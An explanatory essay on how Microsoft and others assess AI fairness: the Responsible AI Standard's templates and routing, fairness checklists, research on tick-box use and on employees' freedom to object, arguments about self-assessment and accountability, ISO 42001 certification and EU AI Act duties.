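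The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, internally or on its own websites. Suppose Microsoft bought software that ranked job applicants. The responsible team would first read the supplier's documentation and check whether the use was restricted or sensitive. A restricted use could not go ahead. A hiring tool would presumably count as sensitive, because it affects people's opportunities, and would go to the central team for review. The responsible team would then assess the risks of using the software at Microsoft, reduce them where appropriate, and record any remaining risks and its reasons for proceeding. After launch, it would monitor the software and tell users about its limitations.

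An unfair hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant whether the employer built it or bought it. But a buyer may not be able to examine the training data or retrain the model, so the buyer's assessment depends heavily on what the supplier discloses.

Scenario requirements apply only to products with particular features or uses. One set covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them. Teams must use techniques to prevent such a system from behaving as if it were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. These requirements would apply to a chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles but not to a spelling checker. Under the old structure, Microsoft would have had to put such rules in a separate document or impose them on products that did not need them.

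### Routing each product to its requirements

Microsoft has not published the factual questions it uses to determine which requirements apply to a generative AI product. The questions might cover whether the product generates images, stores information about its users or takes actions without approval. A developer could answer these in a few minutes.

The main gain is expert time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 2,500 products needs two hours of an expert's attention. If routing shows that 2,000 of them are simple enough for a half-hour check, those take 1,000 hours instead of 4,000. The experts could spend the 3,000 hours saved on the other 500 products, where review matters most, giving each eight hours instead of two.

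Routing also makes decisions more consistent. Two teams with similar products should get the same requirements, even if only one has an experienced adviser. Under the 2022 template, each team decided for itself which goals applied.

The company may lose the discussion that an open question starts. The HEROS team discovered the problem with emergency patients by talking through who the patients were. A factual question such as "Does the system affect access to healthcare?" would correctly send HEROS for review, but it would not reveal that problem or the misleading records of low-income patients. Someone would have to notice those later, in the review or in testing.

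Short answers can also hide mistakes. Suppose software sends 2,000 products down the simple route and 20 of them should have had a full review. If experts checked 100 of the 2,000 at random, they would find one of the 20 on average, but would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Microsoft does not say how many cases its quality checks cover or how often they find an error. Focusing checks on products with unusual answers might catch more errors than random sampling.

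Routing can be combined with discussion. The new Standard still requires teams to assess risks, and more than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on identifying threats from AI agents, such as an agent misusing a tool or gaining permissions it should not have. It is unclear from Microsoft's published account whether teams still hold the sessions on stakeholders and fairness that the 2022 guide recommended. The company could get the benefits of both by using factual questions to choose the requirements and keeping an open discussion for every product that affects people's opportunities.

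### What became of the fairness goals

Microsoft's public documents do not settle whether the redesigned Standard keeps the goals for quality of service (F1), allocation (F2) and representation (F3).

The text of the new requirements does not appear to be public. Microsoft's principles page links to the Standard without giving a version. *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026), a record kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that Microsoft updated its responsible AI page around the time of the announcement. The changes were a link to the new transparency report and a featured blog post.

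Fairness remains one of the six principles, and the principles page still includes the question of how a system might allocate "opportunities, resources, and information" fairly. This question is close to the subject of F2, but it is meant for reflection and does not specify what a team has to measure.

The 2026 transparency report does not mention F1, F2 or F3 by name, and it contains no results that compare demographic groups. Its nearest equivalents are these:

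- **Quality of service:** Microsoft acknowledges that AI works less consistently in many languages than in English. It describes a new ranking of speech recognition systems that covers 39 African languages, but gives no error rates.
- **Allocation:** Systems that prioritize access to healthcare still count as Sensitive Uses. The report gives no rates at which different groups receive a resource.
- **Representation:** Microsoft has added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarking platform. It also cites two papers on representational harms, but publishes no scores.

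The previous year's report had one fairness result. Microsoft tested how well its Phi-4 multimodal model transcribed speech from people of different genders and age groups, in several languages, and found "very minimal differences." The report gave no figures for those differences, so readers can't judge how small they were. It also did not mention race or dialect, which were central to the 2020 study of speech recognition. It did give figures for a related risk. The model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a person's voice in 27 percent of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4 percent.

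The risks that Microsoft names in its 2026 case studies are mostly about harmful content, security and accuracy.

| Product | Main risks named |
|---|---|
| MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate images | Explicit violence, nudity and child safety |
| MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model | Harmful content, risks from agents and misuse for cyberattacks |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks | Attempts to bypass safeguards, hidden malicious instructions, harmful content and inaccuracy |
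| Copilot Health, which answers health questions | Answers without credible sources or without enough information about the user |
| Browse with Copilot, which performs tasks on websites | Hidden malicious instructions and loss of privacy |

The image generators are the most surprising case because F3 clearly applies to them. For MAI-Image-2, the team examined more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found very few that were potentially harmful. The team could have used the same images to check whether the model usually drew doctors as men or cleaners as women, but the case study doesn't report whether anyone did.

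Fairness does appear in smaller ways. Copilot Cowork refuses requests to profile people by protected characteristics. Before release, the Copilot Health team consulted people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and Microsoft's disability and accessibility experts. These are sensible steps, but neither involves a comparison between groups.

None of this shows that Microsoft dropped a fairness goal or stopped testing. The case studies describe the risks a team concentrated on, not necessarily every risk it tested for, and the company may have kept F1 to F3 under new names or moved them into core or scenario requirements. It also publishes documents about individual products, including 20 new cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. A team that has to disclose a gap between groups might do so there. But outsiders can no longer compare the product documents with the current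 requirements, as they could in 2022. Microsoft could restore that check by publishing the fairness requirements, without revealing how any product works.

### Turning an assessment into work items

Assessments can also fail because nobody acts on them after approval. Microsoft's public *RAI Assessment Template*, offered to software teams in 2026, is meant to prevent this by turning each gap into a work item, the kind of task developers already use to plan their work. The template is part of a set of tools in which an AI agent guides a team through the assessment.

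Each item has a priority, an effort estimate, steps to follow and acceptance criteria, which are the conditions for calling the task finished. For the invented speech recognizer that got 18 percent of words wrong for one group and 8 percent for another, a team using the 2022 form might write that it would "improve performance for affected speakers." A work item could instead require an error rate of no more than 15 percent for every group and a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between groups. The task would appear in the same list as the team's other work, where anyone could see whether it was still open.

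The quality of the result depends on what the team writes. The template has space for "verifiable" criteria but sets no fairness threshold. It suggests both demographic parity and equalized odds, although the two generally conflict when the share of people who qualify differs between groups. Its examples of tradeoffs include fairness against performance, but not one fairness measure against another.

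Its scoring system has a more serious weakness. The team scores the assessment out of five on each of five qualities, and a total of 20 or more out of 25 means "Approved."

| Quality | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Clear scope | 5 |
| Identification of risks | 5 |
| Adequate safeguards | 5 |
| Sufficient evidence | 1 |
| Plans for future work | 4 |
| **Total** | **20, "Approved"** |

An assessment could therefore pass with the lowest possible score for evidence. A minimum score for each quality would prevent this.

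Microsoft's *Why RAI Planning?* argues that a structured process is more reliable than an improvised one, whose coverage depends on the expertise of whoever carries it out. The agent applies the same seven categories of threat each time, including amplification of existing bias, and users can start without expertise in responsible AI. This is again the argument for a minimum standard, and it is persuasive for teams that would otherwise do nothing.

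The tools also save time by reducing routine work. According to Microsoft's *Handoff Pipeline*, the agent can create and submit work items for some low-severity findings without asking anyone to confirm them. But if the agent wrongly rates a fairness problem as minor, it could add the problem to the team's list before anyone has considered whom it affects.

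## The case for guides as prompts for reflection

People who see guides as prompts for reflection think the main benefit of an assessment is the team's discussion of whom a product might harm. They see the completed form mostly as a record of that discussion. The HEROS team noticed the problem with emergency patients in such a discussion, although Microsoft's form has no question about these patients.

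On this view, a team that fills in every box without discussion defeats the guide's purpose. It learns almost nothing and may come away believing that its product is fair.

Microsoft partly agrees that guides should prompt reflection. The company tells teams in its guide to treat the assessment as a chance to "pause and explore" the challenges their product raises. It calls the stakeholder exercise "explorative" and advises teams to consider every stakeholder prompt, even if it doesn't seem to apply at first.

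Supporters of this view also prefer to compare the guides to checklists in structural engineering rather than surgery. Surgeons and pilots mostly use checklists to remember steps they already know. Madaio and colleagues point out that a structural engineering checklist instead ensures that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. They think AI fairness is more like structural engineering because people disagree about what fairness means and often have no standard fix to apply. They also acknowledge that there is little research on whether structural engineers' checklists work, so the analogy helps explain the argument but provides little evidence for it.

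### Designing a checklist with practitioners

The *AI Fairness Checklist* came out of a study with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen of the practitioners were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The others included designers, software engineers and consultants.

Madaio and colleagues first held 14 interviews about how people handled fairness at work and what they would want from a checklist. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist but no AI fairness checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at Microsoft drafted a first version of the fairness checklist from existing checklists and research.

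The researchers then held 27 workshops with 38 people, some of whom they had also interviewed. Participants put notes on items they wanted to change and colored dots on those that would be especially easy or hard for their team. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards of a company using a checklist well or badly. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

Many participants worried about missing harms they did not know how to look for. They wanted a formal process. One product manager said that under pressure, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes." They also wanted to adapt the checklist to their product and use it at meetings they already held. A software engineer praised privacy forms that came with one or two rows filled in, which showed what a good answer looked like.

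Several of them also feared that a checklist would give the impression that a team could guarantee fairness by following a procedure. One compared this to security checklists, which had left people wrongly convinced that their software was safe. Another expected teams to "game" any item with a numerical target.

Some of the hopes and fears conflict. One manager imagined a vice president seeing a green, yellow or red fairness rating for each product manager every quarter. Such a rating would give managers a reason to work on fairness, but also to seek a green rating without improving fairness.

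The researchers had not yet tried the checklist with teams, so the study records what people expected of it. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so people who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to take part.

### The social cost of raising a concern

Participants said that before they had any checklist, fairness work depended largely on individuals. An engineer might happen to notice a problem and mention it to whoever sat nearby. Companies rewarded speed, and people who slowed a project down risked criticism. One participant said that with no set point for raising concerns, the only way to raise them was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel."

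Junior staff had more to lose. A designer described a panel at which senior employees told junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers. The designer thought this advice was much easier to give than to follow.

A scheduled question can make it easier to raise a concern. Suppose a junior engineer suspects that HEROS will give low-income patients too little time in bed. Without an assessment, the engineer has to interrupt a planning meeting and argue for a delay. If the agenda already includes the question of which patients might lose access to a bed, the engineer only has to answer it. Madaio and colleagues cite similar findings from medicine. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

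This protection works best when teams are required to answer the question. If using the guide is optional, the engineer must first persuade colleagues to open it, which also singles the engineer out as the person raising concerns. The argument for guides as prompts for reflection therefore depends partly on making them a requirement.

The problems have continued since the first guides appeared. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published over six years, and found that practitioners still had limited training, uneven support from their organizations and too little help suited to their daily work.

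### What the checklist contains

Many earlier checklists were organized around a list of principles. Madaio and colleagues organized their checklist by stage of development, with suggested meetings for each stage, because participants wanted it to fit into their existing work.

| Stage | When to use it | Examples of what the team considers |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Early planning and product approval meetings | Whether the system should exist, and who would gain or lose power |
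| Define | Specification and design reviews | Which fairness criteria to use, and how large a deviation is acceptable |
| Prototype | Code reviews and decisions on whether to continue | How the prototype works for different groups of users, even if it meets the criteria |
| Build | The same meetings, plus reviews before shipping | Whether the production version still meets the criteria |
| Launch | The final review before launch | How people can complain, and when to shut the system down |
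| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Whether unexpected groups are affected, and whether social norms have changed |

The checklist contains no fairness thresholds, so teams set their own. Its items use words such as "scrutinize" to encourage discussion. Under the checklist, a team that cannot reduce a harm should document why and consider abandoning development. Microsoft's 2022 template, by contrast, has no field for whether the system should exist.

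Participants expected items about consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after launch to be especially difficult. Most thought a lack of money or suitable research methods would make it hard to get affected people's views. Several said their teams tracked measures such as revenue and speed after launch but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. The researchers kept both kinds of item in the hope of changing this.

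Teams can remove items that do not fit their product. Some adaptation is necessary because general-purpose guides can be too vague to use, as Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. Discussing which items matter may itself be useful, but a team in a hurry could also remove items because they are difficult.

### How tick-box use happens

People can slip into tick-box use without any bad faith. The HEROS team shows how ordinary pressures could lead there.

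The first pressure is time. The team cannot start development until it has its approvals, so every day spent on the form may delay the product. This gives the team a reason to answer quickly.

The team also knows that reviewers will read its answers. Microsoft's guide states that the answers to at least seven parts of the form are meant to help "potential reviewers" understand the product. This is natural in a document that needs approval, but it encourages the team to sound certain. If the team writes that it does not know whether past stays reflect what patients needed, a reviewer may send the form back with questions. Writing "We will evaluate the data for suitability" is less likely to cause a delay. Microsoft advises teams to document more so that reviewers can help find solutions, but a team will probably do this only if reviewers have rewarded candor before.

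Some questions are also easy to skip. Microsoft tells teams to enter "N/A" in its template for any fairness goal that does not apply. The form later requires a reason, but it has only one box for all three fairness goals. If the team decides that the quality of service goal does apply, it must name the people affected, prioritize demographic groups, explain the possible harm and then meet nine requirements during development. A team that is unsure can therefore choose between writing a sentence and doing what may be weeks of work. The title of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on engaging people who are not already advocates of responsible AI, is an example of the shorter answer.

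Finally, the HEROS team gets credit for finishing the form. A manager's dashboard shows that the form is complete, but not whether anyone discussed low-income patients. The instruction to copy and paste mitigation text makes it even easier to finish without thinking.

Even experts skip checklist items. Madaio and colleagues describe research in which airline pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought other checks covered the same points, and so missed critical actions. The pilots did this even though their own lives depended on the checks, and a product team that skips a question about hospital patients has much less at stake itself.

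### A shallow and a reflective answer

The template's fairness table has three columns for each goal. Here are two invented answers from the HEROS team for the allocation goal (F2).

| Question in the template | Shallow answer | Reflective answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which stakeholders will be affected? | Patients | Scheduled and emergency surgery patients, considered separately because predictions are less accurate for emergencies |
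| Which demographic groups are you prioritizing? | All groups | Patients from low-income backgrounds, especially those who care for children |
| How might each group be affected? | Allocation could differ between groups. We will test for fairness. | Some went home early because of the cost or to look after their children. HEROS may predict short stays for similar patients, and staff may promise their beds to others too soon. We have no income data. We will ask the hospital how to identify these patients and ask doctors when past patients were fit to leave. |

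Both answers fill every box, so a manager who checks only for completeness would accept either. The shallow answer is true, but it gives colleagues nothing to dispute, and a team could paste it into the form for a hiring tool with only one word changed.

The reflective answer could be wrong. A nurse might reply that patients with children leave early because they recover faster at home, which the team could check. The reflective answer also shows that income data is missing. A long answer is not necessarily reflective, since a team could write a page of general statements about fairness without naming a patient who might be harmed.

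### Who feels free to object

A team discussion can produce such an answer only if people say what they think. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied people's "license to critique," or how free they feel to object when their team discusses AI ethics. They recruited 16 people in four groups whose members already knew each other. Three groups were teams from two companies, and the fourth was an activist collective, included for comparison.

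Each group spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user, and discuss the possible harms. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players individually about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

At work, people often limit a discussion by calling concerns "out of scope," which they can do without arguing that the concerns are mistaken. One participant said colleagues ignored concerns about the climate impact of large language models because the company had told them to use the models. Others described pressure to stick to likely harms and technical fixes.

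Formal assessments could also limit what people discussed. One participant said she would not bring her more dystopian worries to her company's "Ethical Impact Assessment" reviews. Another found that her company's internal tools focused more on specific questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, than on the system's effects on society.

Widder and colleagues are therefore more skeptical of checklists than Madaio and colleagues. They note that the *AI Fairness Checklist* opens with a warning that it cannot guarantee fairness and is meant to prompt discussion, but they doubt that a written warning is enough to keep the discussion open. Both groups may be right. A question about access to beds makes it easier for the junior engineer to mention low-income patients, but not to say that the hospital should spend the money on more nurses instead of HEROS.

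What people were willing to say also depended on who was in the room. One participant talked during the game about surveillance software on company laptops, but said she would not have done so in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken herself. She had been told she was "too negative at work" and had begun to save her objections for the issues she cared about most.

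Members of one team said they could speak freely even with their manager playing. However, their job was to advise the company on ethics, so they had more practice at such discussions than most product teams.

Widder and colleagues warn against applying the results of their small study directly to other settings. Still, the results suggest a problem with Microsoft's advice to invite colleagues with different expertise. A mixed group knows more, but its members may be reluctant to contradict each other. Widder and colleagues suggest that a group could start by discussing its differences in power. A team could also collect written concerns before the meeting, so that the most senior person does not set the agenda by speaking first.

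### A checklist used only to start a debate

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026), a training framework, removes most of the incentives for tick-box use. It gives trainees a checklist to help them decide where to begin with a complicated case. The checklist is deliberately incomplete, and trainees don't have to work through every item.

In one exercise, a self-driving taxi picks up an elderly patient at a hospital and blocks an ambulance. Groups of up to seven people have 90 minutes to work on the case:

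1. They use the checklist to find ethical issues and select the most serious.
2. They link each issue to one of seven requirements in a European assessment list, such as human oversight or fairness.
3. They choose up to eight measures from a longer list and justify their choices.
4. If they have time, they look for conflicts, such as a measure that improves safety but reduces privacy.

The groups then spend 45 to 60 minutes comparing and challenging each other's reasoning. The limit of eight measures is useful because trainees playing reviewers often wanted to select dozens, and the limit made them argue about which mattered most. Trainees may also conclude that nobody should use the system, as long as they explain why the available measures are inadequate.

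Prégent and Grinbaum ran 11 trial sessions with 432 people in all. More than half were engineering students at a single event, and only one session, with 15 participants, was specifically for AI researchers and engineers. The trainers made informal observations and did not measure what anyone learned. The trials therefore show that people can complete the exercise, but not that they assess real products better afterward.

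Trainees noticed different problems depending on their background. Those with legal training quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical reliability and safety. Some technical experts concentrated on one problem and overlooked others. Beginners sometimes deferred to the most experienced person in their group, much as participants in Widder and colleagues' study deferred to senior engineers.

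### The limits of reflection

The main objection to relying on reflection is that a company cannot easily check whether it has happened. Microsoft's sign-off table includes a confirmation that the assessment benefited from teamwork, but a reviewer who was not at the meeting must rely largely on the team's account. The written answers are also becoming weaker evidence. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* notes that researchers have begun to use large language models to help practitioners reflect on possible harms. A team could also have a model write the reflective answer about HEROS and never discuss it. A reviewer would learn more by picking one harm and asking a team member to explain it in person.

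Reflection also varies from team to team. If a group of engineers and a group of lawyers assessed HEROS, the engineers might concentrate on outages and the lawyers on discrimination. Each group could have a thoughtful discussion and still miss what the other found. Prégent and Grinbaum advise trainers to accept that some disagreements will remain, which is sensible in a class, but a product team eventually has to decide who gets a bed.

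Even a good discussion may not change the product. During the card game, one man told his teammates for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator, although the team regularly discussed safety. But participants said people spoke freely because the cases were hypothetical, and one had seen colleagues become defensive when discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games were unlikely to change products directly, and more likely to help people find allies for later.

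Requirements can give a discussion more force. A product manager in Madaio and colleagues' study described what happened when their company introduced accessibility checks, which are meant to ensure that people with disabilities can use a product. The checklist made clear what a team had to do, even if only one person asked for a review. Teams still shipped products with accessibility problems at first, but later they began to delay releases until they had fixed the problems.

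## The case that self-assessment lacks accountability

The company ran the accessibility checks that eventually led teams to delay releases, so it could also have weakened or dropped them. Critics of self-assessment have the same worry about fairness guides, because the company chooses the questions, the groups to compare, the acceptable gaps and the reviewers, and seldom publishes the answers. In their view, a stricter assessment form or a better discussion doesn't make a company accountable, because nobody outside it can demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

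### Employees who "own" ethics

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory roles.

These "ethics owners" had to bring outside criticism into companies whose habits of thought had helped cause the problems. Metcalf and colleagues describe three such habits. Under "meritocracy," people assume that a company's talented engineers can judge ethical questions as well as technical ones. Under "technological solutionism," they expect the right checklist or metric to solve a social problem. Under "market fundamentalism," they accept ethics work only if it does not hurt profits.

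Suppose a patients' group complained that HEROS was unfair to people on low incomes. Engineers would decide whether the complaint was realistic, look for a better model and choose a fix that hospitals would still pay for. This might well improve the product, but nobody in the process would have a reason to ask whether hospitals should allocate beds by prediction at all.

One research leader said in an interview that if an ethics process is merely an obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. The potential savings give a company a reason to prevent scandals, but a much weaker reason to prevent harms that never reach the news, such as a patient losing two days in bed.

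Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists may offer only "the illusion of completion." This can happen even when everyone fills them in sincerely. They cite research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and gradually came to accept evidence of danger as normal. A product team could make the same mistake if it accepted each year's gap between groups because the previous year's product had shipped with one nearly as large.

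Companies learn little from each other because they rarely discuss products they decided not to launch or biases they found internally. They can copy a competitor's ethics process without knowing whether it changed a product.

The interviews took place before Microsoft published its 2022 Standard and are better evidence of the pressures on ethics staff than of what happened to particular products.

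### When the law requires the assessment

An obvious remedy is to require impact assessments by law. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Selbst expects companies to keep much of their control even under such a law, because the people with the necessary knowledge work for "the very firms building algorithmic technology."

Selbst describes two goals of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about harms early, while changes are still easy to make. The second is to record their decisions and reasons so that the record can inform regulators and the public. Selbst argues that early reflection will improve products only at companies that want more than bare compliance, but that records can be useful whatever a company's motives. If so, a company that keeps its assessments private gives up the more dependable benefit.

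Under American law, a rejected applicant's lawsuit over a hiring tool may depend on whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory one. The court would need to know which data were available, which alternatives the developer tested and why it rejected them. Selbst points out that companies have little legal incentive to record this information. An impact assessment could supply the missing evidence, but only if the applicant's lawyers could obtain it.

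Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman to explain how a company can avoid the substance of a legal duty without openly breaking the law. Edelman studied employment discrimination law, which is often vague about what employers must do. Employers respond by setting up offices, policies and training, and judges eventually accept these as evidence of compliance, even if the workplace is no more equal. The same could happen with a law that merely told companies to "consider" algorithmic discrimination. A company might have every team complete a form, then show a court its perfect completion rate as evidence of compliance.

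Environmental law offers a precedent. Since 1969, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. Congress gave the law ambitious goals, but the Supreme Court treated its requirements as essentially procedural. An agency must carry out the assessment properly, but it doesn't have to choose the less harmful project.

Selbst therefore recommends that any law on algorithmic assessments define which harms count and set some concrete minimum outcomes. This would give companies less room to reinterpret the rules and let regulators check compliance more cheaply, but companies may aim only for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent. Selbst also doubts that private outside assessors would solve the problem, since they would depend on the companies for business and would want a reputation for being easy to work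 with.

Selbst is more hopeful than Metcalf and colleagues that if respected companies do more than the law requires, others will follow. Microsoft's template has already spread as far as a New Zealand government project, but organizations can copy a form without putting the same effort into completing it.

Selbst prefers open-ended assessment questions, such as why a team chose its data, because the answers can later help explain a problem that nobody foresaw. Yes-or-no answers are much less useful for this. Microsoft's 2026 move toward short factual questions for generative AI could therefore leave a less detailed record, unless teams still explain their reasoning elsewhere.

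### What the toolkits leave out

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied AI ethics toolkits, a term they used broadly for software, worksheets, checklists, cards and guides. In May and June 2021 they searched research papers and Google, found 57 candidates and chose 27 for close study, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Technology companies had produced 16 of them. The sample included the Fairlearn software and two Microsoft exercises, Harms Modeling and Community Jury. Madaio, who had also led the fairness checklist study, worked at Microsoft Research, so some of this criticism came from inside the company.

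The researchers compared what the toolkits asked people to do with the help they gave them.

| What many toolkits called for | What they mostly provided |
|---|---|
| Treating fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one | Code, metrics and procedures for developers |
| Consulting people whom the system affects | Little guidance on how to find them, approach them or give them influence over the design |
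| Collaboration between different professions | Little advice on differences in power between them |
| Employees who speak up about problems | Prompts for reflection and discussion; only one toolkit helped workers organize |

Wong and colleagues argue that this mismatch affects what counts as an ethical problem. If a toolkit leaves out an issue, its users may not see that issue as part of their job. One tool in the sample labeled a model fair if it passed all the tool's fairness metrics. HEROS could be labeled fair in this way if every metric treated past stays as correct.

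The *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit* was an exception because it gives community groups questions to put to policymakers and technology vendors. A patients' group could use such questions to ask a hospital where its predictions came from, without waiting for the product team to consult patients.

Microsoft's 2022 guide addresses part of this criticism. Wong and colleagues found that neither Harms Modeling nor Community Jury explained how to identify specific stakeholders, and the later guide has ten prompts for doing so. It gives less help with involving those stakeholders once a team has identified them. The imaginary HEROS team discusses patients at length, but only among colleagues.

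For teams that want to talk to affected people about quality of service, the Standard suggests Community Jury, one of the toolkits Wong and colleagues criticized. Its instructions advise teams to bring in a "neutral" user researcher to make sure everyone is heard, but Wong and colleagues note that it doesn't explain what would make a researcher neutral. This is a fair criticism if the researcher works for the company whose product is under discussion.

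Wong and colleagues studied documents rather than teams at work, so they could identify gaps that a team would have to fill for itself, but not whether experienced staff filled them.

### Who decides under the 2022 Standard

Microsoft's 2022 Standard is a good test of these arguments because it is stricter than most of the guides the critics had in mind. It still leaves nearly every important decision about fairness to the company.

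| Decision | Who makes it | Required role for affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Which demographic groups to compare | The product team | None; consultation is a recommendation |
| How large a gap to allow under F1 and F2 | The product team | None |
| How to approach tradeoffs under F1 and F2 | The product team, after consulting its attorney | None |
| Which factors justify a remaining gap | The product team | None |
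| Who approves the assessment | Reviewers named under the organization's compliance process | None |

#### Thresholds that reward low ambition

Because teams set their own maximum gaps, a strict team can look worse than a lenient one. Suppose two teams build speech recognizers, and each product's error rates differ by 8 percentage points between groups. One team set a limit of 5 points and the other a limit of 10. F1 requires only the first team to tell customers about the gap, because only that team missed its target. Microsoft expects both teams to try to reduce the difference, but a team that doesn't want to disclose a gap has a reason to choose the higher limit.

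A shared limit for each type of product would remove this incentive, but it would be hard to set for products with many different uses. The company could at least require someone outside the product team to approve each limit before testing begins. Selbst goes further and argues for minimum standards set by a legislature or regulator.

#### Gaps that no redesign can close

F1 applies only to differences that Microsoft can remedy "by building the system differently." This keeps teams from working on problems they cannot fix, but it also excludes some of the most serious gaps. For example, if a voice-controlled door lock often failed for people with severe speech impairments and no known technique would help, the team could conclude that F1 does not apply. The goal would then not require the team to measure the gap or warn customers.

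Instead of redesigning the system, the team could add a keypad or decide not to sell the lock for homes where someone might be trapped outside. Other parts of the Standard would give it some reason to do so, since they require every team to publish its system's limitations and evidence of its accuracy. But the team can publish the gap only if somebody has measured it.

#### Lawyers and affected people

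The rule that teams consult an attorney about fairness tradeoffs and how to document them is reasonable, because adjusting a hiring tool by applicants' race or sex, for example, may itself break discrimination law.

However, the attorney's job is to protect the company. A note admitting that the team could have narrowed a gap but chose not to would help someone suing Microsoft, yet it is the kind of record Selbst wants companies to keep. The Standard gives lawyers a say in how teams write these records, though that isn't evidence that lawyers weaken them.

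By contrast, a team can settle a tradeoff without hearing from anyone who would bear the cost.

The Standard requires every team to document how members of the public can submit feedback, which gives affected people a way to complain once the product is in use. But this will not help a patient who never learns that software predicted the length of their stay, and it gives affected people no say in the original design. Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits similarly treated outsiders as sources of information rather than as people who could shape a system.

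### The companies' replies

Companies can reply that they publish what matters, such as the customer notes that Microsoft's fairness goals require. A hospital that reads about a fairness gap can ask questions, add safeguards or buy a different product, so publication puts some commercial pressure on the developer.

But the customer and the affected person may want different things. A hospital short of beds might welcome a product that predicts short stays, while the patients would not. The notes also leave out much of what a critic would want, such as the harms the team considered and dismissed, or the reviewers' comments. Outsiders could read the completed assessment for New Zealand's GovGPT project because the country's freedom-of-information law applied to it. Such laws generally do not cover a private company's internal forms.

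Microsoft can also point to its Office of Responsible AI, whose staff do not share a product team's deadline. Teams must report Sensitive Uses to this central office and escalate any unresolved issue about the Standard's requirements. The company's refusal to support face recognition at traffic stops shows that central review can lead it to turn down business. Metcalf and colleagues say companies rarely describe such cases, but Microsoft described this one.

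The Standard makes product teams accountable to the company but doesn't make the company accountable to anyone else. Public feedback may reach the central office if employees pass it on, but the Standard gives a patient or job applicant no right to a decision from the office and no way to appeal.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

The companies' best answer to the criticism that they assess themselves is certification by an outside body. In September 2026, Microsoft described itself as one of the few companies with ISO 42001 certification across a broad range of products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot.

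ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. It requires policies, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems. Auditors from a certification body examine documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. They certify this management system but do not certify that the organization's products are fair.

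An audit of the invented speech recognizer, with its gap of 8 points and limit of 10, would settle only some questions.

| Question | Would the audit answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the company have a procedure for assessing effects on people? | Yes |
| Did this team follow the procedure? | Yes, if the auditors included its records in their sample |
| Is the 8-point figure correct? | Not normally, because auditors do not retest the product |
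| Is a 10-point limit fair to users? | No, because the standard sets no maximum gap |
| Can the public read the assessment? | No, because certification does not require publication |

The certificate still has some value because someone outside the company has looked at documents that the public cannot see. A company that neglected its own procedures could also lose the certificate, and customers may insist on it. But the company pays its certifier, so Selbst's concern about assessors who depend on their clients applies here too, although accreditation bodies supervise certifiers to limit this risk. The main limitation is that the company can pass with thresholds it chose itself.

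### What the law requires in 2026

Only governments can force a company to assess discrimination and show the results to someone else. As of December 2026, the European Union has postponed its main rules of this kind, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect.

The EU's AI Act treats AI used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Under the Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, before they use it. A public hospital that used AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private retailer that used the same tool for sales jobs would not.

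According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, the organization must notify a market surveillance authority when it finishes the assessment and provide the document on request. The main reader is therefore a regulator rather than the job applicant, but this is still a large change from a form that only the company's own reviewers see.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers must examine the data behind a high-risk system for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the developer of a hiring tool checks its own compliance with the Act's requirements, without an outside body. European law thus also relies partly on self-assessment, though regulators can inspect the developer's documentation and impose penalties.

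None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It moved the date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment may make fairness testing easier in the meantime. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

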